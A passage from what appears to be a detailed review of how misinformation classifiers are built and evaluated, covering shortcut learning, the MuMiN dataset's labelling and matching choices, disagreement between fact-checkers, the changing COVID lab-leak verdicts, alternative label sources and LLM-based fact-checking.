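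Xiao and Mayer tried to obtain data and code for 50 papers, 36 of which had analysed tweets. They found complete methods or data for 14 papers by searching. They then contacted 27 authors, of whom nine replied and six supplied code or partial datasets. Much of what they got was unusable or out of date. For most of these papers, then, an outsider could not check whether the variables worked as well as reported.

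Researchers' access to data is now improving in the European Union. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and gave X six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

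Free access may still be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report an audit of the research interfaces that Meta and TikTok already offer. They used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed people during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the interfaces. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of the 186 data items that TikTok sends to a user's browser. The missing items included moderation labels and markers showing that the platform had reduced a post's ranking.

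Account variables from Meta's interface describe only the larger accounts. Spread variables are hard to interpret because the builder can't tell whether a post travelled slowly because few people liked it or because the platform had demoted it. Researchers can also collect public pages with their own software or ask users to donate their data, and Boutopoulou recommends developing these routes alongside official access.

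### What each kind of variable catches

A classifier can use the wording of a post as soon as it appears, without any information about the author. Xiao and Mayer found that 80% of the article-level methods that disclosed their variables used word frequency, genre or sentiment (how positive or negative a text sounds). These variables can catch clickbait, recycled rumours and the output of sites with a recognisable style, but they also wrongly flag people who write emotionally about real events.

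Classifiers that rely on writing style miss falsehoods in plain prose. For *Truth over Tricks*, Herun Wan and colleagues took questions from quiz-style datasets and turned right and wrong answers into short statements. A false one might say that the capital of Greece is Thessaloniki. The tone of such a sentence doesn't show that it is false, and classifiers that did well on ordinary misinformation datasets scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

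Satire resembles fake news in style, and some researchers have used articles from satirical websites as examples of fake news. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues warn that humour then becomes a confounding variable, so the classifier may learn to recognise jokes instead of misinformation. Such a classifier would flag a satirical story about camels replacing buses but miss a humourless fabrication. The CLARITI team avoided this by leaving claims with the verdict "satire" out of MuMiN, but a model trained on that dataset is given no labelled satire and may treat it like any other exaggerated text.

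One of Xiao and Mayer's replications shows that a classifier's very high score on one dataset can be a poor guide to its performance on another. They replicated a neural network that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021 to label news articles as real or fake. Its accuracy was 0.995 on ISOT, a dataset of 45,000 stories, but 0.521 on FA-KES, which has 804 stories about the war in Syria. Labeling every FA-KES story true would have scored 0.530, since 426 of them were true.

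All the true articles in the network's training data came from Reuters, so Xiao and Mayer suspected that it had learned the agency's house style. In May 2023 they took 100 articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*. They then made a second version of each set, falsifying half the articles by changing names and statistics and negating verbs while keeping the style. The network scored 0.727 on the original Reuters set and 0.673 on the original *Times* set, but 0.507 and 0.492 on the edited versions.

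The network clearly failed to distinguish accurate articles from ones with altered facts. The evidence that it had learned Reuters' style in particular is weaker, because its scores on the two sets of original articles did not differ significantly. The test articles were also newer than its training data, which may have lowered both scores.

Information about the source lets a program judge an article that nobody has checked yet, but the program misjudges accurate stories on badly rated sites and errors in respected outlets. Ratings also don't cover the newest sites, and new ones appear often, since the median misinformation site lasts four years, according to a 2021 survey that Xiao and Mayer cite. Some builders instead use technical records, such as a site's age, hosting company and security certificates. In one study that did this, all the real news sites in the training data were still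 running but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so the classifier may have learned, in part, to recognise abandoned websites.

Account variables describe the poster's profile, account age, followers and the people they talk to. Classifiers that use these variables find more accounts like those investigators have already exposed, but miss new groups and ordinary people who rarely post falsehoods. Some methods also infer a user's race or political party, which Xiao and Mayer think could reinforce existing biases.

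Their second replication was of TrollMagnifier, a program that Saeed and colleagues published in 2022 to find trolls on Reddit. Saeed and colleagues trained it on the activity of ordinary accounts and of accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian trolls. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results but found that the program used only six variables, all totals such as the number of direct replies to trolls, and no information about timing. Only one variable, how often an account commented on posts that trolls had also commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6. Most of the others did no better than chance.

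That variable makes sense if trolls work in groups. But anyone who often joins popular discussions will run into trolls, and someone who goes there to argue with them will look especially suspicious. Xiao and Mayer suggest that people sorting the accounts by hand might do at least as well as the program.

Spread variables, such as the speed and pattern of sharing, depend less on language and topic than wording does. Classifiers that use them catch rumours that are already popular and groups of accounts that work together to push the same material. They also wrongly flag true news that goes viral and campaigners who coordinate openly.

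Inputs based on replies and sharing also make it harder to act early, which is one of the main reasons for automating detection. An hour after a rumour starts, there is almost no pattern of sharing to measure. Nielsen and McConville wanted to act on stories before they went viral, yet their model learned from replies and retweeters that had accumulated by the time of collection, in many cases years after the post. A fairer test would give the classifier only the reactions that existed an hour after posting, but that requires a record of when each one happened.

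Images alone predicted the labels poorly in MuMiN. Nielsen and McConville trained an image-only model on the posts that had pictures, and its macro-F1 was 0.53, 0.52 and 0.49 on the small, medium and large versions of the dataset. Always predicting the more common label scored about 0.49 on each. This 2022 baseline didn't use captions, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with both pictures and text. But a great deal of visual misinformation pairs a genuine picture with false words, and a photograph of a flood contains the same pixels whether or not the caption gives the right year. Image variables are better suited to finding altered pictures or copies of ones that fact-checkers have already rated. They can wrongly flag an honest post that uses a picture popular with people who spread rumours, such as a stock photograph of a syringe.

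Whichever variables a builder picks, people who know what a classifier looks for can often avoid it.

### When a classifier learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on whether the content is true. Builders choose proxies deliberately, but a model can find shortcuts that nobody intended, including ones that come from how the dataset was assembled. If most of the false examples happen to be gloomy, for instance, the model can do well on that data by detecting gloom.

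Wan and colleagues looked for four possible shortcuts in 16 datasets: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2.

The researchers first used separate programs to sort the texts by each cue, such as positive or negative sentiment. They then split the data so that the link between the cue and the label was reversed in the test set. For sentiment, the training set might contain only negative misinformation and positive true items, and the test set only positive misinformation and negative true items. For comparison, they also trained the model on a random sample of the same size.

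The table gives results for a classifier built on DeBERTa, a widely used text model. The averages are calculated from the study's scores for the individual datasets.

| Cue | Average accuracy, random training sample | Average accuracy, link reversed | Datasets where accuracy fell / stayed the same / rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81% | 57% | 13 / 1 / 1 |
| Style | 82% | 73% | 8 / 5 / 3 |
| Topic | 82% | 73% | 12 / 2 / 2 |
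| Perplexity | 81% | 54% | 14 / 1 / 1 |

The sentiment row covers 15 datasets because the comparison was undefined for one. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, reversing sentiment cut accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%. On AntiVax, which contains tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 90.2%. The percentages suggest that many test sets held only a few dozen texts, so the score for any one dataset is less reliable evidence than the pattern across all of them. A dataset where accuracy held up may still contain shortcuts, since the model may have been using some other cue.

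The team then created shortcuts on purpose. It had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite texts in contrasting ways, such as formally and informally, without changing the content. Again the cue went with one label in training and the other in the test. Averaged over the 16 datasets, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7% when the cue was tone and to 6.4% when it was simple or complex vocabulary. Accuracy would have stayed near 80% if the model had ignored tone and been about 50% if it had guessed, so it must have based nearly every prediction on tone.

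Classifiers trained on texts with added sentiment also improved by up to 26.7% on separate tests of recognising sentiment, without being trained for those tests. Rewriting the texts to sound like younger or older authors had little effect on accuracy, which was 74.6%, probably because the differences were too subtle for even human experts to spot. Most of the rewriting barely affected language models that judged the texts without training for the task, but their accuracy was much lower to begin with, at 54% to 59%.

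This design was deliberately extreme. Few real datasets link tone and label perfectly, and even more rarely is the link exactly reversed when the model is used. The experiment measures how readily a model relies on a shortcut when one is available, and the loss of accuracy in ordinary use would usually be smaller.

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every text before both training and testing. This raised DeBERTa's accuracy in the tone experiment from 6.7% to 52.5%, which is still close to chance.

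### Three tests for a suspect variable

Builders can check their own data for these problems before anyone uses the classifier. The simplest test is to remove one variable at a time, retrain the model and see how much the score changes. Xiao and Mayer did this with a 2018 program by Baly and colleagues that rated 1,066 news websites for factual reliability and political bias. It combined articles and Wikipedia pages with information about each site's social media accounts, web address and traffic. On 11 of 12 test sets, the text variables alone performed about as well as the full set, so the program was in effect a text classifier and had the same weaknesses. On five of the six test sets for political bias, the text variables alone did better than the full set.

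Removing a variable to test how much the model relies on it can be falsely reassuring when variables overlap. If popular accounts tend to be old, removing the follower count may change nothing, because the model can get similar information from the account's age. Builders should therefore also remove related variables together.

A second test is to train a model on only the suspected shortcut. Suppose a classifier trained on whole posts has a macro-F1 of 0.80, and a model given only the number of exclamation marks scores 0.74. The classifier may be doing little more than counting exclamation marks, or it may be using better information that happens to lead to the same answers. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

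Reversing the link, as Wan and colleagues did, can help to settle it. Say a builder has 2,000 labelled posts and suspects that the classifier is responding to anger:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 700 | 300 |
| Not misinformation | 300 | 700 |

If a dataset of 2,000 posts contains 700 angry falsehoods, 700 calm accurate posts, 300 calm falsehoods and 300 angry accurate posts, a program that labeled every angry post misinformation and every calm post accurate would be right about 1,400 of them, or 70%. To test whether a classifier relies on anger, the builder trains it on those 1,400 posts and tests it on the other 600, where anger predicts the wrong label. The builder also trains it on 1,400 posts chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If it scores 78% on the random split and 75% on the reversed one, it relies little on anger, though it might rely on another cue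 that nobody thought to test. If it scores 78% and 30%, it relies heavily on anger. Adding 400 calm falsehoods and 400 angry accurate posts would bring every group to 700, and anger would then no longer predict the label by itself.

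## Collecting and labelling the examples

Whether anger predicts the label in a dataset depends on which posts the builders collected and whose judgement they used to label them. Nielsen and McConville recorded each of these decisions for MuMiN, so readers can ask what a different choice would have changed.

They began with Google's Fact Check Tools API, which lets programs search a large collection of published fact-checks. They searched it for "coronavirus" and "covid", translated into 70 languages, and listed the 115 organisations whose work came up. They then collected everything those organisations had ever published, which came to 128,070 checked claims.

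Searching for pandemic terms was an efficient way to find active fact-checkers, but it missed any organisation that had closed before 2020. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) built *FACTors* more slowly, starting from the membership lists of two fact-checking networks and writing a separate program to collect claims from each English-language member. This gave them 118,112 claims going back to 1995, but none from Reuters, *The Washington Post* or Deutsche Welle, because the programs could not collect from their websites.

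### From free-text verdicts to two labels

Fact-checkers word their verdicts in many ways. Those in MuMiN include "Pants on fire", "Three Pinocchios" and "Broadly correct", as well as a remark that a figure was right for one measure of British poverty in one year. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study of fact-checkers, reports that some organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, publish whole sentences instead of ratings. A sentence can explain which part of a claim is true, but a classifier with two outputs can't represent that information.

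Nielsen and McConville sorted 2,500 different verdicts by hand into "factual", "misinformation" and "other". They counted "mostly true" as factual. They put "half true" and "half false" under misinformation because, they argued, a statement with a significant false part is misleading. They dropped claims whose verdicts fell under "other", such as "Questionable" and "More complex than that".

They then trained a language model on the 2,500 examples, translated into English, and used it to classify the remaining verdicts. On 1,000 new verdicts its macro-F1 was 0.99 for the two main categories and 0.92 with "other" included, which implies an F1 of about 0.78 for "other" alone. MuMiN's ground-truth labels therefore come partly from another classifier, which is weakest on verdicts where the fact-checkers did not commit either way. If it misclassifies one of these, an unresolved claim can enter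 the dataset labelled as settled.

A finer scale preserves more of what the fact-checkers meant, but it is harder to apply. Altuncu and colleagues used six ratings: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. They used simple rules to rate 72,309 fact-checks and trained a model to rate the other 45,803, many of which had no recognisable rating. The model was right on 85% of test cases. If it was equally accurate on the 45,803, about 7,000 of its labels were wrong before the team reviewed the 1,564 least certain ones.

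*VeriTaS* (2026), a dataset of about 36,000 claims, uses four separate scores instead of a single scale. Several language models read each fact-checking article and score whether a picture or video is authentic, whether it appears in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. These scores let a builder distinguish accurate but misleading reports from fabrications and decide later which to flag. The dataset excludes the 0.9% of claims on which the models disagreed strongly, but models can also agree on a wrong answer.

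### One hundred verdicts under four rules

Suppose a builder has collected 100 verdicts: 10 true, 10 mostly true, 20 half true, 20 mostly false, 35 false and 5 unclear. The table shows the result of applying four rules, all of which drop the unclear verdicts.

| Rule | Misinformation | Not misinformation | Left out | Share labelled misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuMiN's rule: half true is misinformation | 75 | 20 | 5 | 79% |
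| Leave half-true claims out | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73% |
| Half true is legitimate | 55 | 40 | 5 | 58% |
| Only "false" is misinformation | 35 | 60 | 5 | 37% |

The share of misinformation is more than twice as high under the first rule as under the last, although nobody has rechecked any claims. The choice of rule also changes what the classifier learns about legitimate content. Under the last rule, 40 of the 60 "not misinformation" examples are claims that fact-checkers rated half true or mostly false, so a classifier trained on them would learn to let such claims through.

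Real collections are more lopsided than this. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) covers 214,646 claims that fact-checkers published between 2019 and 2024 using ClaimReview, a standard set of tags that lets search engines read fact-checks. It puts 76.3% of them in a "false" group that includes "mostly false" and "misleading", 19.4% in a "not clear" group that includes "half true" and "missing context", and 4.3% in a "true" group.

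MuMiN is about 95% misinformation mainly because fact-checkers seldom publish the verdict "true", not because of the half-true rule. Misinformation would make up 94.7% of the claims if a builder left out the unclear group, and 95.7% if the builder counted the whole group as misinformation. The share would change greatly, to 76%, only if the builder treated the unclear claims as legitimate.

### Finding posts that match the claims

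For each claim, the MuMiN software picked out five key phrases and requested the first 100 tweets containing each one. It accepted only tweets from the day of the claim and the three days before. This produced about 30 million tweets, and requiring at least five retweets reduced them to about 2.5 million. A lower minimum would have included more local rumours, but also more posts that nobody read. The collection already took several months on a single computer.

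Ending the search on the day of the claim keeps out most posts written in response to the fact-check. But when a fact-checker hadn't recorded the date of a claim, the team used the date of the review. A review may appear well after a rumour has peaked, when more of the people posting about it doubt it.

Nobody read the tweets to see whether they made the claim. The software turned every claim, tweet and article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared the lists. For embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

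cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction and lower the more they differ. The team released three versions of the dataset with different minimum similarities.

| Minimum similarity | Claims | Twitter threads | Share labelled misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12,914 | 26,048 | 94.8% |
| 0.75 | 5,565 | 10,832 | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 2,183 | 4,344 | 92.7% |

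Even the most lenient version contains only a tenth of the 128,070 claims. Raising the minimum to 0.80 removes another 83% of those.

Nielsen and McConville's examples show the kinds of matches that lower similarity settings allow. At 0.70, the software paired an article saying only that a nurse had fainted with a claim that a nurse who had helped to make the Pfizer vaccine had fainted and died. At 0.75, it paired a news report that the army had detained Aung San Suu Kyi with a claim that a photograph showed her during her arrest in Myanmar's 2021 coup. The army had detained her, so if the photograph showed something else, an accurate report would be linked to a false claim.

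Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing. A tweet saying "this photo isn't her" would score almost as high as one saying "this photo is her". So the tweet labels in MuMiN record whether a tweet discusses a claim that fact-checkers rated as misinformation, not whether the tweet endorses it. A doctor who debunks a vaccine rumour can get the same label as the person who started it.

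The links could also have come from ClaimReview, which has fields for the addresses of posts in which a claim appeared. These would give more reliable matches, but fact-checkers don't fill in every field. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition for research teams, worked in the opposite direction. Programs started with a post and searched a database of fact-checked claims for a match. A person could then confirm each match. At a minute per thread, someone could have read the whole 0.80 version of MuMiN in about 72 hours.

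### Why the team left the data unbalanced

Two COVID-19 datasets, CoAID and MM-COVID, include articles from trusted news outlets to provide more true examples. MuMiN leaves such articles out because somebody has usually doubted a claim that reaches a fact-checker, but not an ordinary news story about interest rates, and a model might learn only that difference.

Later evidence supports the decision. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) audited many datasets and found that in both CoAID and MM-COVID a few common words predicted the label too well. The audit did not establish that the added articles were the cause.

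Refusing left few factual claims for testing, though. Going by the published proportions, the largest MuMiN version has only about 53 in its test set, and the smallest about 13. A few lucky or unlucky predictions can therefore noticeably change a model's score on the factual category.

The team could also have looked for fact-checkers who publish more true verdicts. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that 28.65% of articles by Snopes, an American fact-checking website, rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 10.95% at PolitiFact. People had questioned these true claims, so they resemble the false examples more closely than ordinary news does. But a dataset that took its true examples from Snopes would lean towards the subjects Snopes covers most.

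### Whether fact-checkers agree with each other

A label copied from one organisation is more trustworthy if another organisation would have given the same one. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column. Of 1,503 fact-checks from 2013 to 2016, only 77 overlapped, and the two organisations agreed on 49 of those (64%), according to the summary by Altuncu and colleagues. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements around "half true" and "mostly false".

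Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two fact-checkers agreed on 64% of claims and would have agreed on 25% by chance, kappa would be 0.39 / 0.75, or 0.52. That is also the value in the abstract of Lim's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), and the abstract describes it as much lower than social scientists accept when people classify data.

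Lee and colleagues reached a much happier conclusion. They used software to match Snopes's articles with PolitiFact's from 2016 to 2022 and found 749 Snopes claims with a counterpart. The ratings were identical for 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then went through the other 228 by hand:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as "miscaptioned" | 98 |
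| The two concentrated on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts really conflicted | 1 |

The real conflict was over whether the word "anyone" in a column by the politician Ben Carson meant only immigrants. A typical difference in focus concerned the claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false, but PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

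Lim measured whether the published ratings match, and Lee and colleagues asked whether the mismatches reflected real disagreement. Someone who builds a dataset by copying ratings automatically doesn't see the reasons for the mismatches. Even after Lee's team merged "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true", 193 of the 749 claims (26%) still had ratings in different categories. Some of these differences would do no harm in MuMiN, which drops unclear verdicts. Others would give two near-identical claims opposite labels, and in 57 cases the matching software had made a mistake.

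Other comparisons found levels of agreement between these two. Altuncu and colleagues report that five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks during the 2022 presidential election. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact had rated Donald Trump's statements. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but hardly ever disagreed on whether it was basically true or false. That is reassuring for a two-category classifier when cases are clear, but much less so for half-truths.

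CLARITI keeps only claims with unanimous verdicts, but this rule rarely excludes a claim, because most claims have been checked by only one organisation and so have no conflicting verdicts. In the English-language collection by Altuncu and colleagues, more than one organisation had checked only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6%.

Where several verdicts exist, builders often take a majority vote, which gives every organisation the same weight. Altuncu and colleagues would rather weight organisations by credibility. Their illustrative formula gives more weight to organisations with experience and a large output, and less to those with a political slant. It needs more work because it doesn't measure how often an organisation's verdicts are right.

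### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers can examine only a tiny part of what people post, and they don't choose it at random. According to *Listen to What They Say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2023), those who work with Facebook and Instagram review only items that have reached a certain number of views and reactions. Their ratings also train the software that chooses what they see next, so kinds of misinformation that it misses at first may stay missing from the training data.

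Where politicians hold office also affects how often their claims are checked. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that the big national fact-checking organisations had not kept up with the size of the American political system in the 2022 elections, and that many state and local politicians received little attention. A classifier trained on the resulting verdicts learns from many claims about presidents and few about state senators.

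Critics also accuse fact-checkers of political bias in choosing which politicians to check. The Daily Signal, a conservative website, counted 68 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact put 85% of the Republican claims and 39% of the Democratic ones on the false side of its scale. PolitiFact says that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. These numbers can't show whether PolitiFact is biased, since they could come from a biased choice of claims, real differences in honesty, or both.

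Whichever explanation is right, the name of a Republican politician predicts the label "misinformation" in such data, so a classifier can learn to rely on the name instead of anything about the claim.

### How the laboratory-leak verdicts changed

The verdicts on COVID-19's origin are a well-known example of labels that went out of date. In September 2020 PolitiFact checked the virologist Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus was man-made. PolitiFact wrote that scientists had shared the genome thousands of times and that any alteration would have left evidence in it, as quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers*. It also reported that health authorities had repeatedly said the virus did not come from a laboratory, according to the news report *Facebook reverses course, won’t ban lab virus theory*.

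Early in February 2021 Facebook started removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. That month it also wrongly labelled an article by the British journalist Ian Birrell, in the online magazine UnHerd, as "False Information" and greyed out its picture. According to Murray (2021), Birrell argued that the World Health Organization's investigation in Wuhan had been brief, its research flimsy and the make-up of its team questionable.

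UnHerd (2021) could not find out who had made the decision or why. Facebook removed the label the next morning and apologised for what it called a mistake. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe the labelling as automatic, but Facebook did not say in its apology whether a person or a program was responsible.

In May 2021 the science writer Nicholas Wade published an article arguing that the coronavirus had most likely leaked from a laboratory. Facebook labelled it "Missing Context" and directed readers to a fact-check from 2020, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Facebook ‘Fact Checks’ Scientific Piece Arguing Coronavirus Originated in Chinese Lab* (2021). PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on 17 May. Later that month, Facebook stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made, which it had done for nearly four months, Fortune (2021) reported. In a statement quoted by Soave (2021),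 the company cited continuing investigations and advice from public health experts.

Yan, Wade and Birrell made different claims. Yan said someone had made the virus. Wade thought it had escaped from a laboratory, which could also happen to a natural virus collected for study. Birrell criticised an investigation. Evidence against genetic engineering counts against Yan's claim, has less bearing on Wade's and none on Birrell's. But all three use the words "Wuhan", "laboratory" and "virus", and a program that links texts by similarity could easily apply the verdict on Yan's claim to the other two.

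The contents of a dataset also depend on when it is compiled. Under MuMiN's rules, a dataset compiled at the end of 2020 would include the man-made claim as misinformation, but one compiled in June 2021 would leave it out, because by then the claim was disputed and had no clear verdict. A classifier trained on the earlier dataset would keep flagging the claim until someone retrained it.

Verdicts change more often than this famous case might suggest. PolitiFact's *Corrections and Updates* lists 709 fact-checks. Most of the changes may be small and may not have affected the rating, but a builder who downloaded the verdicts only once would not know whether any ratings had changed since.

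### Other places to get labels

Builders who find fact-checkers too slow, too few or too selective have several alternatives.

| Source | What gets the label | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | One claim | Somebody researched it and published the evidence | Few claims, and most of them false |
| Publisher ratings | Every article on a website | Millions of labels for little work | Wrong for good articles on bad sites and for errors on good ones |
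| Users' reports | A post that somebody doubted or disliked | Fast and very numerous | Many concern spam, opinions or offensive material |
| Community Notes | A post whose note people with different views found helpful | Requires agreement across camps | No label for a post without a note |
| Language models | Anything the builder submits | Cheap, and available for any post | The same error can recur across thousands of labels |

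Labelling articles by their publisher's rating produces by far the most labels per hour of work. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, used this method to label 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, more than 300 times the number of claims in MuMiN. They took the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website whose ratings correlate well with those of professionals.

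The method assumes only that articles from reliable publishers are more likely to be accurate than articles from unreliable ones. The ratings date from October 2024, but the articles are from 2017 to 2022. MuMiN leaves satire out, but Verhoeven and colleagues treated satirical websites as unreliable, so a model trained on their labels would learn to flag the camel story. They masked publishers' references to themselves so that a model couldn't simply recognise the publisher. They recommend the dataset for testing how well classifiers handle new material, where size and variety can make up for some wrong labels.

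Users of Facebook and Instagram submitted hundreds of millions of "false news" reports in June 2020. Etienne and Çelebi read 8,975 of the reported items from France, Britain and the United States. Many had nothing to do with false news, and 58% of the items from French Instagram were spam, scams or fake offers. Some reports were about claims that no fact-checker could reasonably investigate, such as one neighbour accusing another of poisoning a cat. The researchers traced 55% of the inaccurate reports to four types of user and showed that a simple classifier could recognise them. Reports filtered in this way could help fact-checkers decide what to read first. They are much riskier as training labels, because people also report accurate posts that they dislike.

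A Community Note must pass a demanding test to be published, and most posts never get one, so a post without a note may still be inaccurate. A note may also add context to a post that is true. Notes aren't fully independent of professional fact-checkers, since their writers can cite fact-checks as evidence. *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) set out to measure that reliance in notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. Of the certified fact-checking organisations it lists, 59 publish mainly in English, while 24 languages have only one organisation each.

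Language models can label posts much faster than fact-checkers can, but their agreement with existing labels varies widely between datasets. When Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, access to web search, its F1-score was 89% on FEVER, a set of claims that researchers had written from Wikipedia sentences, but 34% on Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours. Newer models may do better, but a low score doesn't always mean the model is at fault, because some claims are too vague for anyone to label correctly.

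### An audit of words, dates and vague claims

Thibault and colleagues collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them closely, 36 of short claims and nine of longer texts. They ran three checks.

The keyword check used a simple program trained to predict the label from only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, ignoring words such as "the". Its macro-F1 should have been close to the 50% expected from guessing. It scored far higher on six datasets of claims and six of longer texts, which suggests that they contain shortcuts. In one of these datasets, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all the tweets that mentioned politicians were labelled "false", with some variation only for those about Trump. Tweets containing "vaccines" or "Pfizer" were always labelled "false", and those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" were always labelled "true".

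The time check gave the program only a tweet's date, or the first three digits of its identification number, which roughly indicate when someone posted it. On two widely used datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the program could predict the labels extremely well from this alone. This can happen when builders collect their true and false examples at different times. The model then learns which events were in the news, and this doesn't help it classify next year's posts.

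Nasir's neural network did almost perfectly on ISOT, which failed both checks, and no better than guessing on FA-KES, which passed both. This fits Xiao and Mayer's suspicion that the network had learned something other than truth. Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because a dataset that passes may still contain a shortcut in words or punctuation they don't cover.

The last check was whether anyone could judge the claims. For example, a reader can't judge "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Eight people rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and a language model rated 8,700. Every rater, including the model, rated at least half the claims as impossible to judge from the text alone. Web search helped, but in most datasets more than a quarter of the claims still failed. The people rated only about 42 claims per dataset, so a dataset that narrowly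 failed might pass with a different sample. The language model rated 300 per dataset, and its ratings were usually more lenient but led to similar conclusions.

Several datasets that passed this check, including FEVER and HoVer, consist of claims that researchers wrote from Wikipedia. LIAR, which contains real statements from PolitiFact, and X-Fact, which contains fact-checkers' claims in 25 languages, both failed. Builders may therefore have to choose between claims that are clear and claims that people actually make. Longer texts did better because they include their own context. For short claims, Thibault and colleagues suggest including the speaker, the date and the surrounding paragraph. Builders can easily save these details when collecting a claim but may be unable to recover them later.

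### The supply of new verdicts

A dataset built from fact-checks depends on people continuing to publish them. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that tracks fact-checkers worldwide, counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, still more than twice as many as ten years earlier (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). But more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 started, the first time closures outnumbered openings by three to one.

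Money is the main reason. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the total, were in Meta's programme at the start of 2025. Those that answered an industry survey got an average of about 45% of their 2024 revenue from Meta, which has since ended the programme in the United States. In a more recent survey of over 100 fact-checkers, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff during 2025.

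Some of the fact-checking operations in the agreement studies have already closed. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its author, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025, so nobody can repeat Lim's comparison with new verdicts. Logically Facts closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. If a language has only one certified organisation, its closure could end the supply of professional labels.

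Ryan reports that the number of fact-checks tagged with ClaimReview fell from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to about 38,000 in the same months of 2025. Google announced in June 2025 that it would phase out the display of these tags in its search results, which removes one reason for publishers to add them. The API that MuMiN's builders used is a separate service.

Researchers can also use Fact-Check Insights, a free dataset from the Duke Reporters' Lab that doesn't depend on Google. It held more than 240,000 claims in June 2024, and the lab updates it daily. The lab removes some duplicates and standardises the names of the fact-checking organisations, but it mostly leaves their ratings as they wrote them, so researchers still have to decide how to label a claim rated "half true".

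## Using a language model instead of a trained classifier

Builders who can't get enough good labels can use a large language model without building a training set. They give the model their written definition of misinformation along with a post, and it returns a verdict and an explanation, often after searching the web.

Many people already use chatbots this way. On X, they ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, about posts they doubt. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts on which users had prompted it, mostly for information or verification. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind. Programs also write Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field evaluation of such notes, cites an article whose headline attributes half of all notes on X to eight AI bots.

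### From a post to a verdict

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that fact-checkers follow and that teams in the lab's annual competition try to automate. A system picks out a claim worth checking, looks for an earlier fact-check of it, gathers other evidence, reaches a verdict and writes up the reasons.

Finding the study behind a claim is hard because people write things like "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work" without a link. The system has to work out which study they mean before it can check whether the study found that. One of the competition's tasks consists only of identifying the study.

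The evidence can come from a web search or from a collection that the builder has put together, and it often conflicts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, offer one way to weigh it. For each item, a language model decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The model also gives the item four scores from 0 to 1, and their average is the item's quality. Here are invented scores for the rumour that a hospital's emergency department has closed for the night:

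| Evidence | Stance | Directness | Match of people, places and dates | Reliability | Factual content | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's notice that it is open | Refutes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| A neighbour's post that it is closed | Supports | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

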